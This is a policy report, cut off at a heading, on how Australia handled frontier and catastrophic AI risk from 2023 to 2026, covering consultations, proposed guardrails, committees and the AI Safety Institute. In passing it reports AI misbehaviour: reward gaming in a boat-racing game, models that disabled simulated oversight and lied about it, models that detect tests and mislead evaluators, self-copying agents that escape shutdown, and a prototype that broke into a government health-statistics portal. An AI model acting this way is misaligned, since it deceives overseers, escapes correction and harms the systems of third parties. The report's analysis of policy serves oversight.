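# Frontier and catastrophic AI risk in Australian AI policy

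## What frontier AI risk is and who handles it in Australia

Frontier AI risk is the chance of serious harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, either because people use them to do damage or because the models act in ways nobody intended and people struggle to stop. The Australian government opened a consultation on AI rules in June 2023. It later proposed binding requirements, dropped them in favour of existing law, and founded an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. On 10 November 2026, it announced six safety and security duties for frontier AI companies, some weeks after learning that an OpenAI model had broken into a government health-statistics website. Parliament has not yet passed the duties into law.

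### The models and the risks

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is one that people can use or adapt for many purposes, directly or inside other systems. For example, the language model behind a chatbot can draft a letter, write computer code and, once a software firm builds it into a product, sort a hospital's referrals. A program that only reads chest X-rays is not general-purpose.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models count as frontier changes as better ones are released. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023 but is now far behind. The government similarly defines frontier AI companies as the developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). This definition doesn't specify how many companies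 qualify.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass casualties, society-wide breakdown or harm as severe as human extinction. The term covers a pandemic started by a deliberately engineered virus, but not a chatbot's bad tax advice.

Misuse means that people deliberately use a model to do harm, as when a criminal group uses one to find security holes in hospital software and then breaks in. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or methods that its developers or users did not intend, which can happen even when nobody means harm. Charlton gave an example in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he delivered as assistant minister in July 2026. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with points for hitting targets along the course. The system never finished the race, but it outscored every human player by circling endlessly in a lagoon, catching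 fire and ramming other boats.

Loss of control is an AI system acting outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily correct or stop. The boat was not an example, because the researchers could switch it off. An example would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) that copies itself to other computers, so that shutting down the first computer doesn't stop it. Misalignment can cause loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes another cause, in which somebody deliberately instructs or designs a system to escape control.

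### A country that imports its models

Australia gets most of its AI from overseas. When Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit (2024) opened an inquiry into AI in the public sector, it assumed that most of the tools were foreign and asked whether this created a sovereign capability problem. For frontier systems, Australia depends almost entirely on foreign developers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, and the companies that spend this much are mostly American and Chinese.

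The developer, the training and the weights (the numbers that training adjusts to produce the finished model) are therefore usually abroad. Australian law applies most easily to the deployer, the organisation that uses the model, such as a bank or hospital. But the deployer usually cannot look inside the model or change it. Nor did it choose the training data or run the safety tests. The developer did both before any Australian customer signed a contract.

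A model also doesn't have to be on sale in Australia to cause trouble there. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the OpenAI model that got into the health-statistics portal in June 2026 was a prototype still in training. It therefore had no Australian deployer to answer for it. OpenAI told the government in September, in a message to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day. Between June and September, Charlton told his Sydney audience that the time to get ahead of misaligned behaviour was while it remained confined to the testing lab, but such behaviour had already occurred outside the lab and OpenAI had not yet told the government.

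Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can run or alter the models. This lets Australian researchers examine them directly. But Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that they can run it where no company is monitoring.

The Australian government has some leverage because AI companies want Australian customers, as well as land and renewable power for data centres. OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already warned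 in July against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies", according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Training models in Australia would bring at least part of the process within easier reach of Australian law, although the companies would still be based overseas.

### The evidence governments had

Governments that attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to get a shared account of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. The report makes no policy recommendations. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

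The evidence of malicious use, or misuse, is already substantial for cyber attacks. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. They could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more. The evidence is less direct for biological and chemical weapons. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices build such weapons. It remained hard to assess how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold people back.

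Malfunctions range from everyday unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, to loss of control. The systems reviewed lacked the capabilities that a loss of control would require, but the trend was less reassuring. In laboratory experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. The length of task that agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models had also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a developer could release a model with a dangerous capability that testing had missed.

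These reassuring judgements are a year old and rest on research from before December 2025. The June 2026 incident fell far short of loss of control as defined in that research. But it showed a model getting round restrictions on a live government website, whereas most of the evidence of such behaviour in the research came from experiments.

Systemic risks come from widespread use more than from any single model's failure. Two examples are disruption of the labour market and the weakening of people's capacity to think and choose for themselves. Australian officials and researchers don't usually mean either of these when they refer to frontier risk.

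The Australian Government had access to findings before the 2026 edition came out. Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency, sat on the advisory panel, and the industry department published summaries of two interim updates on its website. The Australian Government's *First key update* (2025), from October, reports that AI systems may detect that they are being evaluated and mislead the evaluators. The Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025), from November, reports that 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks that year, but that implementation was mixed and outsiders found the commitments difficult to verify. Both updates came out before the government released its National AI Plan in December 2025.

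Bengio and colleagues call the question of when governments should act an evidence dilemma, because rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Charlton leaned towards acting early on frontier risks because he thought that by the time the evidence is undeniable, it may be too late to get ahead of them.

### Who does what in Canberra

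The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has led on AI policy for most of the period. Ed Husic was its minister until May 2025. Tim Ayres then took over as Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science, with Andrew Charlton as Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy. Ayres and Charlton announced the AI Safety Institute in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. The Institute is part of the department. It tests models and advises the rest of government but has no regulatory powers.

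The Prime Minister's department has had a larger role since July 2026. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced an Office of AI there in *AI in Australia's interests*, to speed up planned national AI standards. Most of the announced content of those standards concerned data centres and creative work. In *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*, the law firm Gadens expected the office to consolidate AI work across government and work closely with Ayres and Charlton.

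Security is a separate responsibility. *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of the Australian Government's National AI Plan, names the Department of Home Affairs as the national security policy lead on AI. The department works on protecting critical infrastructure, coordinates a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI, and oversees the security rules that federal bodies must follow when they authorise AI systems. Its minister, Tony Burke, also holds the cyber security portfolio. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, belongs to the defence portfolio under Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles. According to technical advice in an ASD annex, quoted in Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*, frontier AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from days to hours.

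Under the plan, sector regulators handle everything else and keep responsibility for AI harms in their own fields. The Therapeutic Goods Administration covers AI in medical devices. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission issue guidance to banks, insurers and other financial firms. Charlton defended this arrangement as "faster rules", because these bodies already understand their sectors. That argument is fair for a faulty diagnostic tool but weaker for a frontier model in training, which does not yet belong to a sector. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, the regulator that the government announced in November 2026 would handle such models, working with the Institute.

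Parliamentary committees investigate and make recommendations, which the government may decline. The Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence reported in November 2024, and ministers took until April 2026 to reply. The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with members from both houses, moved faster, finishing within about three months. According to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), the opposition Coalition initiated the joint committee and the government agreed to support it.

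### The main steps, June 2023 to November 2026

Webb and colleagues, who are commercial lawyers, see a period of intense regulatory activity, while researchers at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, see a record of delay, reactivity and fragmentation. The sequence of events partly supports both views.

- June 2023: The industry department opens its consultation on safe and responsible AI.
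- November 2023: Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit.
- January 2024: The government publishes an interim response and says it will consider mandatory rules for high-risk AI.
- March 2024: The Senate sets up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence.
- May 2024: Australia signs the Seoul Declaration at the second summit.
- September 2024: The government proposes ten mandatory guardrails and publishes a voluntary safety standard.
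- November 2024: The Senate committee calls for a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI.
- May 2025: Ayres succeeds Husic.
- November 2025: Ayres and Charlton announce the AI Safety Institute.
- December 2025: The government releases the National AI Plan, which relies on existing law.
- April 2026: The government replies to the Senate committee.
- May 2026: Australia signs agreements with the British and Canadian AI safety institutes.
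- 18 June 2026: An OpenAI model gains unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal.
- 15 July 2026: Albanese announces mandatory national AI standards and the Office of AI.
- 20 August 2026: Both houses set up the joint committee.
- September 2026: OpenAI reports the June incident, and the government commissions a rapid review.
- 12 October 2026: The joint committee writes to Albanese to recommend independent experts inside leading AI companies.
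- 10 November 2026: The government publishes the rapid review, accepts all 18 recommendations and announces the six duties.
- November 2026: The joint committee delivers its final report, with more than 40 recommendations.

### Five questions for judging a policy

A voluntary standard, a summit declaration and a law with penalties are hard to compare directly, but five questions apply to all of them.

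1. Does it name the risk? "AI risk" can mean a biased hiring tool or a model that helps somebody make a pathogen. A policy on the first may be perfectly sound and do nothing about the second, so the text has to mention serious misuse or loss of control, or at least impose something that plainly bears on them.

2. Does it define the models covered? Rules that attach to uses, such as AI in recruitment, miss a model that nobody has put to use yet. Rules that attach to models need a test for which ones count. The amount of computing power in training is one candidate, but Bengio and colleagues found that gains increasingly come from refinement after the initial training and from extra computing at the time of use, so a fixed threshold may go stale. "Most advanced" keeps up with the frontier, provided that somebody has the job of deciding who is on it.

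3. Does it bind the developer? This requires legal force, an obligation on the company that builds the model as well as on its customers, and some means of enforcement against a company whose staff and servers are overseas.

4. Can government test for itself? Model evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. It takes skilled staff, computing power and access to the model, preferably before release. Access that depends on a company's goodwill is worth having, but the company can withdraw it. Even good access has limits if the model can recognise a test.

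5. Can government act when something goes wrong? Officials first have to find out, which in 2026 took them until September for an event in June. They then need to know which agency is in charge, and that agency needs powers it can use quickly, for instance to demand information or order a company to suspend a model. With an open-weight model there may be no company able to withdraw it, and the remaining options are to defend the likely targets and pursue the people misusing it.

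## General-purpose models in the 2023 consultation and the 2024 guardrail proposals

Between June 2023 and September 2024, the Australian Government published a discussion paper on AI rules, an interim response to the submissions, and a proposals paper with ten draft guardrails. The discussion paper had little on frontier models. By September 2024, the industry department was proposing to make the guardrails mandatory for every general-purpose model, because nobody could foresee all the uses of such a model. The government never enacted the guardrails, but they were its first detailed account of what a frontier developer should have to do.

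### The June 2023 discussion paper

Six months after ChatGPT's release, Husic used *Safe and responsible AI* to announce the discussion paper and a companion paper, hoping to start a discussion about safeguards. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2023), the department drew on a rapid scientific report from March 2023 and focused on legal and practical ways to support responsible AI.

The department wrote about large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. According to the National Law Review's *Australian Government Contemplates Asimov’s Omnibus* (2023), a key concern was transparency, because these models are often opaque and depend heavily on their training data. The department called the extent of the risk from advances such as generative AI uncertain and thought it was time to consider whether to do more.

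Its draft method sorted AI systems into risk tiers. An organisation would rate the likely impact of its system, find the matching tier and apply the controls listed for that tier. High-risk systems were those with "systemic, irreversible or perpetual" impacts, a description that an engineered pandemic would easily meet. The two examples were surgical robots and the software that makes decisions in self-driving cars. Both had a known use, and the method relied on knowing the use to rate the impact. The developer of a general-purpose model that nobody had yet put to use would have had little to rate.

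The department also excluded national security and purely military uses from the paper's scope, but included AI with both civilian and military applications. The exclusion removed the most natural place to discuss cyber attacks and weapons.

McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) wrote *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, a submission for the Gradient Institute, an independent nonprofit that researches AI safety and ethics. They focused mainly on the frontier gap and distinguished application risk from development risk. Application risk comes from using a system for a particular purpose, such as detecting credit card fraud, and they thought existing regulators could handle it with some help. Development risk is present in the model before anyone chooses a use for it. Developers cannot predict which capabilities will emerge as they train with more computing power, and a test that finds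 no dangerous capability doesn't prove that there is none, because a user may later stumble on a prompt that elicits one.

They argued that the discussion paper neither acknowledged nor addressed risks of this kind. They wanted developers to show that a frontier model was safe before releasing it, as drug makers must. They thought GPT-3 was almost certainly not a frontier model and an unreleased early version of GPT-4 almost certainly was. Some of their evidence was weak. They wrote that language models could already help people make chemical weapons and pandemic agents, but in 2026 Bengio and colleagues were still unsure how far practical obstacles hold novices back. Their point about the tiers, which did not depend on that claim, reappeared in the government's own documents.

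### The interim response of January 2024

The consultation ran from 1 June to 4 August 2023. It drew more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government’s interim response*. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) gives a fuller account.

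Frontier models appear there under systemic risks. Submitters had described them as potentially dangerous and warned of unpredictable harms on a scale and at a speed not previously possible. Many wanted ex-ante rules, which apply before any harm occurs, for frontier models whose harms would be difficult or impossible to reverse. Their suggestions included testing before release and licences for high-risk AI development. Submitters also proposed human oversight of critical decisions, in case a system's objectives differed from those of the people using it. Like the Gradient Institute, some argued that sorting risks into tiers would miss unpredictable risks, particularly in frontier models.

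The government accepted much of this. It concluded that the existing framework did not sufficiently address the risks of frontier models and recognised a need to consider specific obligations for people who develop, deploy or use them. It also committed to supporting global action on "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI", which is strong language for an Australian government document of the time.

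The list of actions was more modest. The government promised to consult on mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings, have its National AI Centre develop a voluntary standard, and look into watermarks for AI-generated material. None of these domestic actions was specific to frontier models. The frontier commitments were all international, chiefly to carry out the Bletchley Declaration and support the scientific report that came out of the same summit.

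The government also kept describing its domestic target as AI in "legitimate, but high-risk settings". That phrase covers a hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to see first, but not a criminal group that uses AI to write malware. Taken literally, the wording left deliberate misuse to the separate frontier obligations, which the government had so far agreed only to consider.

### Two routes into "high-risk"

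Eight months later, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) set out the guardrails. The department concluded that the current regulatory system was not fit for purpose. It also observed that Australia had few rules for the upstream development of AI, unlike for gene or nuclear technology.

This time the department explicitly discussed loss of control, though briefly. It linked the concern to AI agents and the possibility of automated processes departing from the constraints people set. It judged the likelihood and severity unclear because there was little research. Its reasons for regulating before harm occurs included catastrophic harm "such as via weaponisation", and it cited pharmaceuticals, chemicals and climate change as fields where governments already take a precautionary approach. Most of its detailed examples were of other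 kinds of harm, as would be expected in a list of harms that had already happened. They included biased CV screening, a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error, and deepfake pornography.

An AI system could count as high-risk in two ways. The first was through its known or foreseeable use. An organisation would consider the risks to individuals' rights, their physical or mental health and safety, their legal position, particular groups, and the broader economy, society and environment. It would then consider how severe and widespread the effects might be. A service that decides whether job applicants are suitable would be high-risk, while software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not.

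The second route covered "advanced, highly-capable GPAI models" whose applications nobody could fully foresee. The department's reasoning was close to the Gradient Institute's. By the time anybody could foresee a particular harm from such a model, it might be too late to prevent it, so the obligations had to apply to the model itself.

The department adapted a Canadian draft law to define a GPAI model as one "capable of being used, or capable of being adapted for use" in many different ways. The definition depends on what a model can do, so a developer cannot escape it by declaring a narrow purpose. But it sets no minimum level of capability, so a small language model that a student trains to summarise and translate articles would meet it, as would GPT-4. The department had introduced the second route as one for advanced models, but then proposed to apply guardrails to all GPAI models because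 all of them pose unforeseeable risks.

The department considered two foreign approaches. Canada's bill treated every general-purpose model as inherently high-risk. The European Union's AI Act imposes some duties on all such models and further duties on those that pose "systemic risk", which depends on their capabilities and reach. The department leaned towards the Canadian approach, but asked whether the guardrails should apply to all general-purpose models and whether some models should face only a subset of them.

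### The compute question

The department asked how to identify high-risk models if only some were to count as high-risk. The options were to judge a model against the same principles as any other AI system, to use technical capability such as FLOPS (for example, a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26), or to rely on advice from a scientific panel or the government, or on other indicators.

A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The paper's glossary defined FLOPS as operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed, but compute thresholds for AI models normally count the total operations in the training run. A cluster of chips that performs 10^18 operations a second would reach 10^25 operations after about 116 days, and 10^26 after a little over three years. The European Union presumes systemic risk above 10^25, while President Biden's 2023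 executive order set its main reporting requirement at 10^26. If Australia had chosen 10^26, some models with extra duties in Europe would have had none in Australia.

Compute is a practical test because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to examine. The department also regarded compute as a significant predictor of risk. But a threshold set in 2024 could soon miss models that gain much of their ability from work done after initial training.

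The principles alone would have been a poor substitute. They cover the effects of a use, and the second route existed because not all uses of these models are foreseeable. A scientific panel could keep up with the frontier, but its decisions would be slower and easier to dispute. One workable arrangement would have been to use compute as a first filter and let the panel add or remove models. The government shelved the guardrails before deciding which approach to take.

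### What a frontier developer would have had to do

The department wanted to assign each duty to whoever was best able to carry it out. Deployers can seldom examine or alter a model, so developers would have taken on the duties that require doing so. Six of the ten guardrails bear most directly on frontier risk.

The proposed risk management guardrail would have required developers to identify known or foreseeable risks, remove or reduce them, and watch for new ones. The developer of a GPAI model would have had to consider every use its clients could foreseeably make of it, while each client would have assessed only its own use. The department expected organisations to consider how end-users might misuse a system, so the duty would have covered the use of a model to help with cyber attacks or weapons. The department also said a risk might be severe enough for the organisation to reconsider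 deployment.

Loss of control was less certain to count as a foreseeable risk. The department had called its likelihood unclear, and in 2024 a developer could have argued that it was not yet foreseeable. Laboratory experiments and the break-ins of 2026 have since made that argument much harder to defend. This guardrail also dealt mainly with foreseeable risks, even though GPAI models came under the guardrails because of their unforeseeable ones.

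**Testing before and after release.** The department proposed requiring developers of GPAI models to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to elicit harmful behaviour, and to look for dangerous or emergent capabilities. Developers would also have had to evaluate the model's weights, training data and architecture, and continue monitoring after release.

This guardrail would probably have caught the most misuse. Testers can ask a model for help with a pathogen or a cyber intrusion and see how much it helps. The same tests might reveal that a model can deceive people or evade oversight, but a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. The department did not specify a result that should stop a release, and it did not require anyone outside the company to do the testing. The duty to test also applied before a system went on the market, so it might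 not have covered the OpenAI prototype that got into the health-statistics portal in June 2026 while still in training.

The human control guardrail would have required developers to build systems that people could understand, oversee and intervene in. Where constant supervision was impractical, people would have had to be able to review what the system had done and reverse its decisions. This guardrail came closest to addressing loss of control, and it would have ruled out an agent that its operators could not stop.

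Human oversight works best for decisions such as a refused loan, which an employee can review and overturn. Nobody can undo the action of an agent that has already sent stolen data to a stranger. The department also placed this oversight in the deployment phase, so it might not have covered an agent that escaped during development. The guardrail would have achieved very little against misuse, because a criminal who directs an AI agent is a human in control of it.

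**Transparency along the supply chain.** The developer would have had to tell deployers about the model's capabilities, limitations and risks, its data sources and the main design decisions, subject to protection for trade secrets. Deployers would have reported adverse incidents and significant failures back to the developer. For example, a hospital whose AI assistant invented drug doses could have alerted the developer, which could then have corrected the model for all users.

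This would have spread information about misuse and misbehaving agents only among the businesses involved. The department noted that the European Union requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to a public authority, but it did not propose an equivalent. The June 2026 incident involved no deployer that could have reported it, and this guardrail would not have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government.

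Developers would have had to keep records of a model's design, training data, testing, capabilities and safeguards, and give them to authorities on request. These records would have helped investigators after an incident of either kind. Any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art GPAI model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities would also have had to disclose the training run to the Australian Government. This was the only obligation in the paper that applied specifically to the most advanced models.

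This disclosure would have let officials know which models were coming before a product existed or any Australian customer signed up. But the department did not define "large", set a deadline or explain what officials could do with the information. It also left the developer with an awkward judgement, since emergent capabilities are by nature hard to predict. Disclosure alone would not have prevented misuse or loss of control, but it could have helped the government ask questions earlier.

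The conformity assessment guardrail would have required someone to certify compliance with the other guardrails before a model went on the market, and to repeat the assessment at intervals and after any significant change. The department left open whether the developer, an outside assessor or a government body would do this. The choice matters because submitters in 2023 had warned that companies assessing themselves would underestimate their risks. The assessor would check for a risk process, test results and records, but a company could have all of these and still release a model with a dangerous capability that its tests had missed.

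The other four guardrails, which covered published accountability processes, data governance, notices to people dealing with AI, and complaints, have less bearing on frontier risk. Data governance included cybersecurity, but the department wrote mainly about protecting data. It did not discuss the theft of a finished model's weights, which would let the thief run the model without its safeguards.

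### An open-weight model that Australians modify

These duties would have been hardest to apply to open-weight models. For example, an overseas laboratory could publish the weights of a capable language model. A software firm in Brisbane could then download them and retrain the model to sort referrals for medical clinics, while a criminal elsewhere in Australia could download them, remove the safeguards and use the model to plan attacks on hospital networks.

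The laboratory would be the developer of a GPAI model and would have the full set of duties, including adversarial testing before release, a conformity assessment and, if the model were advanced enough, disclosure of the training run. The department did not settle whether posting weights online for anyone to download counts as placing a product on the Australian market.

The Brisbane firm would probably become a developer as well, because the draft definition covered anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models, and retraining is a form of adaptation. The department asked how far a deployer should be able to adapt a model before becoming a developer. Under the European rule it cited, substantially modifying the system or selling it under one's own name is enough.

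As a developer, the firm would have to test the altered model and assess its conformity, which would require knowing how the laboratory had trained and tested the original. The laboratory would have to give the firm this information, but the two have no contract, and the laboratory may not know that the firm exists. If the firm found a dangerous fault and reported it, the laboratory could publish a corrected version but could not withdraw the copies already on other people's computers.

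The criminal also formally counts as a developer, because the definition includes individuals who adapt models, but nobody would expect him to commission a conformity assessment. Once he has the weights, the only remaining protections are the criminal law and the hospitals' own defences. The last chance for a guardrail to help was when the laboratory tested the model before publication. If he had used the model without altering it, he might have counted as an end-user, and the guardrails did not apply to end-users.

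The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, had already registered an industry standard in June 2024 with specific obligations for platforms that distribute open-source models. The standard deals with material such as terrorist content and child sexual exploitation, so it would not have addressed whether a model could help someone hack into a hospital's computers. The department asked for further views on what developers and deployers of open models should have to do, and on how to stop companies from calling a model open just to avoid the rules.

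### Three ways to put the guardrails into law

The statute behind the proposed guardrails would determine whether they could bind an overseas developer. In 2023 submissions, industry groups mostly preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones. The department then offered three legislative options and asked for views on them.

The first option was to write the guardrails into existing laws one sector at a time. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, and changes could be gradual. But the government could introduce pre-release obligations only where a sector's law already allowed for them, as therapeutic goods law does. Many existing laws also bind organisations that use AI in their business but not those that develop it.

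The second was a framework act with common definitions and guardrails. Its provisions would take effect only when other laws referred to them, and existing regulators would enforce them with their existing powers. The department warned that this option, too, might not impose obligations on upstream developers.

The third option was an Australian AI Act with an independent regulator. The department described this as the option that would extend obligations to developers, with exemptions where existing law was already adequate. The drawbacks it listed were complexity, possible duplication, and the time and money needed to set up or expand a regulator. The first option might have been enough for an ordinary medical device, but a frontier model still in training does not belong to any sector, so only the third would clearly have worked for regulating one.

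### Objections and replies

Consultation opened on 5 September 2024 and closed on 4 October. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) counted 275 published submissions by 17 October. Researchers and advocates also argued for rules for frontier AI in submissions and open letters.

The most obvious complaint about covering all GPAI models was that the category was too loose. In its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, the Reserve Bank of Australia objected that the department's description of these models as able to generate human-like text, images and videos from simple prompts "lacks specificity". The bank wanted more clarity but made no specific recommendations. The distinction McCalman and colleagues drew in 2023 suggests a narrower alternative, in which special rules would apply only to models capable enough to threaten public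 safety, and ordinary regulation would cover GPT-3 and anything weaker.

The department could defend its broad definition by pointing out that those who set a threshold don't know in advance what a model can do. That is a good reason to require a basic check of many models, but a weaker one for giving a student's translation model the same obligations as the next GPT. The department seems to have recognised this, because it asked how to adapt the guardrails for low-risk and high-risk GPAI models. Adapting them this way would have moved Australia towards the European two-level arrangement.

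Cost was a related worry. The department acknowledged that record-keeping can be a major burden, especially for small and medium-sized firms, and suggested letting them keep less detailed documents. It also expected organisations to build the guardrails into existing processes, and it kept the rules close to foreign ones so that companies could reuse their compliance work in several countries. Frontier developers can afford to test their models and keep records. The cost would have fallen hardest on small firms covered only because the definition was broad, so a narrower definition would have answered much of this objection too.

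Not all of industry opposed the proposal. The Australian Information Industry Association welcomed it and urged the government to put the guardrails in place before the next election (AIIA, 2024). This is not surprising, since the association had taken part in the temporary expert group that advised on the guardrails, but it shows that at least one technology lobby preferred early rules in line with international models to a longer wait.

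Some submitters in 2023 wanted rules to stay technology-neutral so they would not go out of date. HTI (2024), the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, pointed out that neutrality is only the default in Australian law and that some statutes explicitly cover particular technologies. The department itself drew comparisons with gene technology and nuclear technology. Frontier models are a reasonable candidate for technology-specific rules, provided that the test for which models are covered can change as the technology does.

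Enforcing the guardrails against overseas developers was the hardest problem, and the one the proposals did least to solve. The department described its options as guardrails for those developing and deploying AI "in Australia", but noted that developers build most of the highly capable GPAI models elsewhere. It left the means of enforcement to depend on the choice of legislation. Its main answer was to align Australia's requirements with those of larger markets, so that overseas developers would already meet most of them and Australia would rarely have to force them to comply.

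That reply depended on the larger markets keeping their rules. Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order the same month. The European Union's act survived. Australia would still have had some leverage over a company with Australian customers, but much less over a laboratory that releases its model weights for free and has no Australian revenue.

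### The voluntary standard

On the same day as the proposals, the government released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), a set of ten guardrails that organisations could start using at once. The standard was for organisations throughout the supply chain and was also meant to show them what future legislation might look like. The first nine guardrails closely matched the proposed mandatory ones, as the department's *Introduction to the standard* explains, while the tenth replaced conformity assessment with continuing engagement with the people an AI system affects. But the department wrote the first version mainly for deployers, as the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, notes in its *TCA Summary* of both documents. An insurer buying a customer-service chatbot could use the standard to ask its supplier for test results, put a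 member of staff in charge and keep proper records. The standard had much less guidance for the company that had trained the underlying model, and that company faced no penalty for ignoring it.

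## The 2025 choice of existing law and what it left uncovered

The guardrail consultation closed in October 2024, and 14 months later the government released a national AI plan without the guardrails. In between, a Senate committee urged it to name general-purpose models in a new AI law, while the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, urged it to hold off. The government chose to rely on existing laws and the regulators that enforce them. It kept to that policy on frontier models until November 2026, when it announced duties for frontier AI companies.

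### The Senate committee's call to list general-purpose models

*Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of the November 2024 final report of the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, recommends that the government pass a dedicated AI law for the whole economy. This was the third option in the government's own September paper. The chapter also recommends that the law define high-risk uses through general principles and an open-ended list of examples, and that the list explicitly include general-purpose models, such as large language models.

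This was an odd entry for a list of uses, since a model is not really a use. It would have made general-purpose models high-risk regardless of their intended use, and their developers would have faced stricter requirements on testing, transparency and accountability.

The Senate committee's *Introduction and background* defined frontier models as general-purpose systems with capabilities that "could severely threaten public safety and global security", for example by designing chemical weapons or evading human control. It also called preventing catastrophic uses a key consideration for regulation.

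But the senators listed general-purpose models mostly for reasons other than frontier risk. They objected to the developers' secrecy, market power and record of avoiding accountability, and to their use of copyrighted and personal material without consent. Amazon, Google and Meta had irritated the committee by evading questions about their training data. The senators did mention the breadth and scale of the models' possible applications, which is closer to the frontier concern. Still, a law based on these complaints could have dealt mainly with training data and barely addressed pathogens.

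Some of the companies had argued that compliance would be burdensome. The committee answered that firms with the resources to develop these models have the resources to comply. That is true of Google, but less true of a small firm that adapts an existing model. The boundary of the general-purpose category also needed more work, because the committee's examples included AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

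In their *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds, two Coalition senators on the committee, accepted an AI act only as a last resort, for gaps that amendments to existing laws could not fill. They worried about harm to productivity, which was barely growing. They also thought that sufficiently robust principles would make a list redundant. That argument was weaker, because principles about uses could miss a model whose uses nobody had foreseen. The senators were not content with existing law either, and accused the government of "complete inaction" on threats to cyber security and national security.

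### The Productivity Commission's advice

In December 2024, Treasurer Jim Chalmers asked the Productivity Commission to identify reforms that would raise productivity, including through data and digital technology. The Commission released its interim report on 5 August 2025, shortly before a government roundtable on economic reform. It advised the government to review current rules for gaps and to pause its move towards mandatory guardrails, as Capital Brief reported.

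The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), sets out a sequence of tests. A reviewer first asks how much risk a particular use of AI adds compared with the status quo, then whether existing rules cover that risk, perhaps with better guidance or enforcement. If they don't, the reviewer considers how to amend them. An AI-specific rule is justified only if the existing framework can't be adapted well enough and a technology-neutral rule would be unworkable or inadequate. The Commission explicitly applied this "last resort" principle to laws like the European Union's AI Act and to the Australian guardrails.

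The Productivity Commission's reasons were economic. It thought AI would probably raise multifactor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) by more than 2.3% over a decade, adding roughly A$116 billion to GDP, though it stressed that these estimates were uncertain. It warned that badly designed regulation could stifle the investment and adoption behind those gains.

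The sequence suits a bank that uses AI to assess loans, but it suits a new frontier model less well because, like the 2023 risk tiers, it requires the reviewer to begin with a particular use. The economic argument is also weaker for frontier rules than for general ones. Many of the Commission's examples of productivity gains came from ordinary businesses, such as miners running autonomous trucks and banks detecting fraud. Requiring a few overseas developers to test their models would cost those businesses little, unless the developers responded by delaying or withholding releases in Australia.

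The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (2025), published a week after the interim report, argued the opposite, that delaying safeguards could expose people and institutions to significant harm. The government's position was closer to the Commission's. The government released its plan on 2 December. The Commission published its final report on 19 December, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*. By then the Commission could welcome the government's choice and call the guardrails the government's "previous proposal".

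### Frontier AI in the National AI Plan

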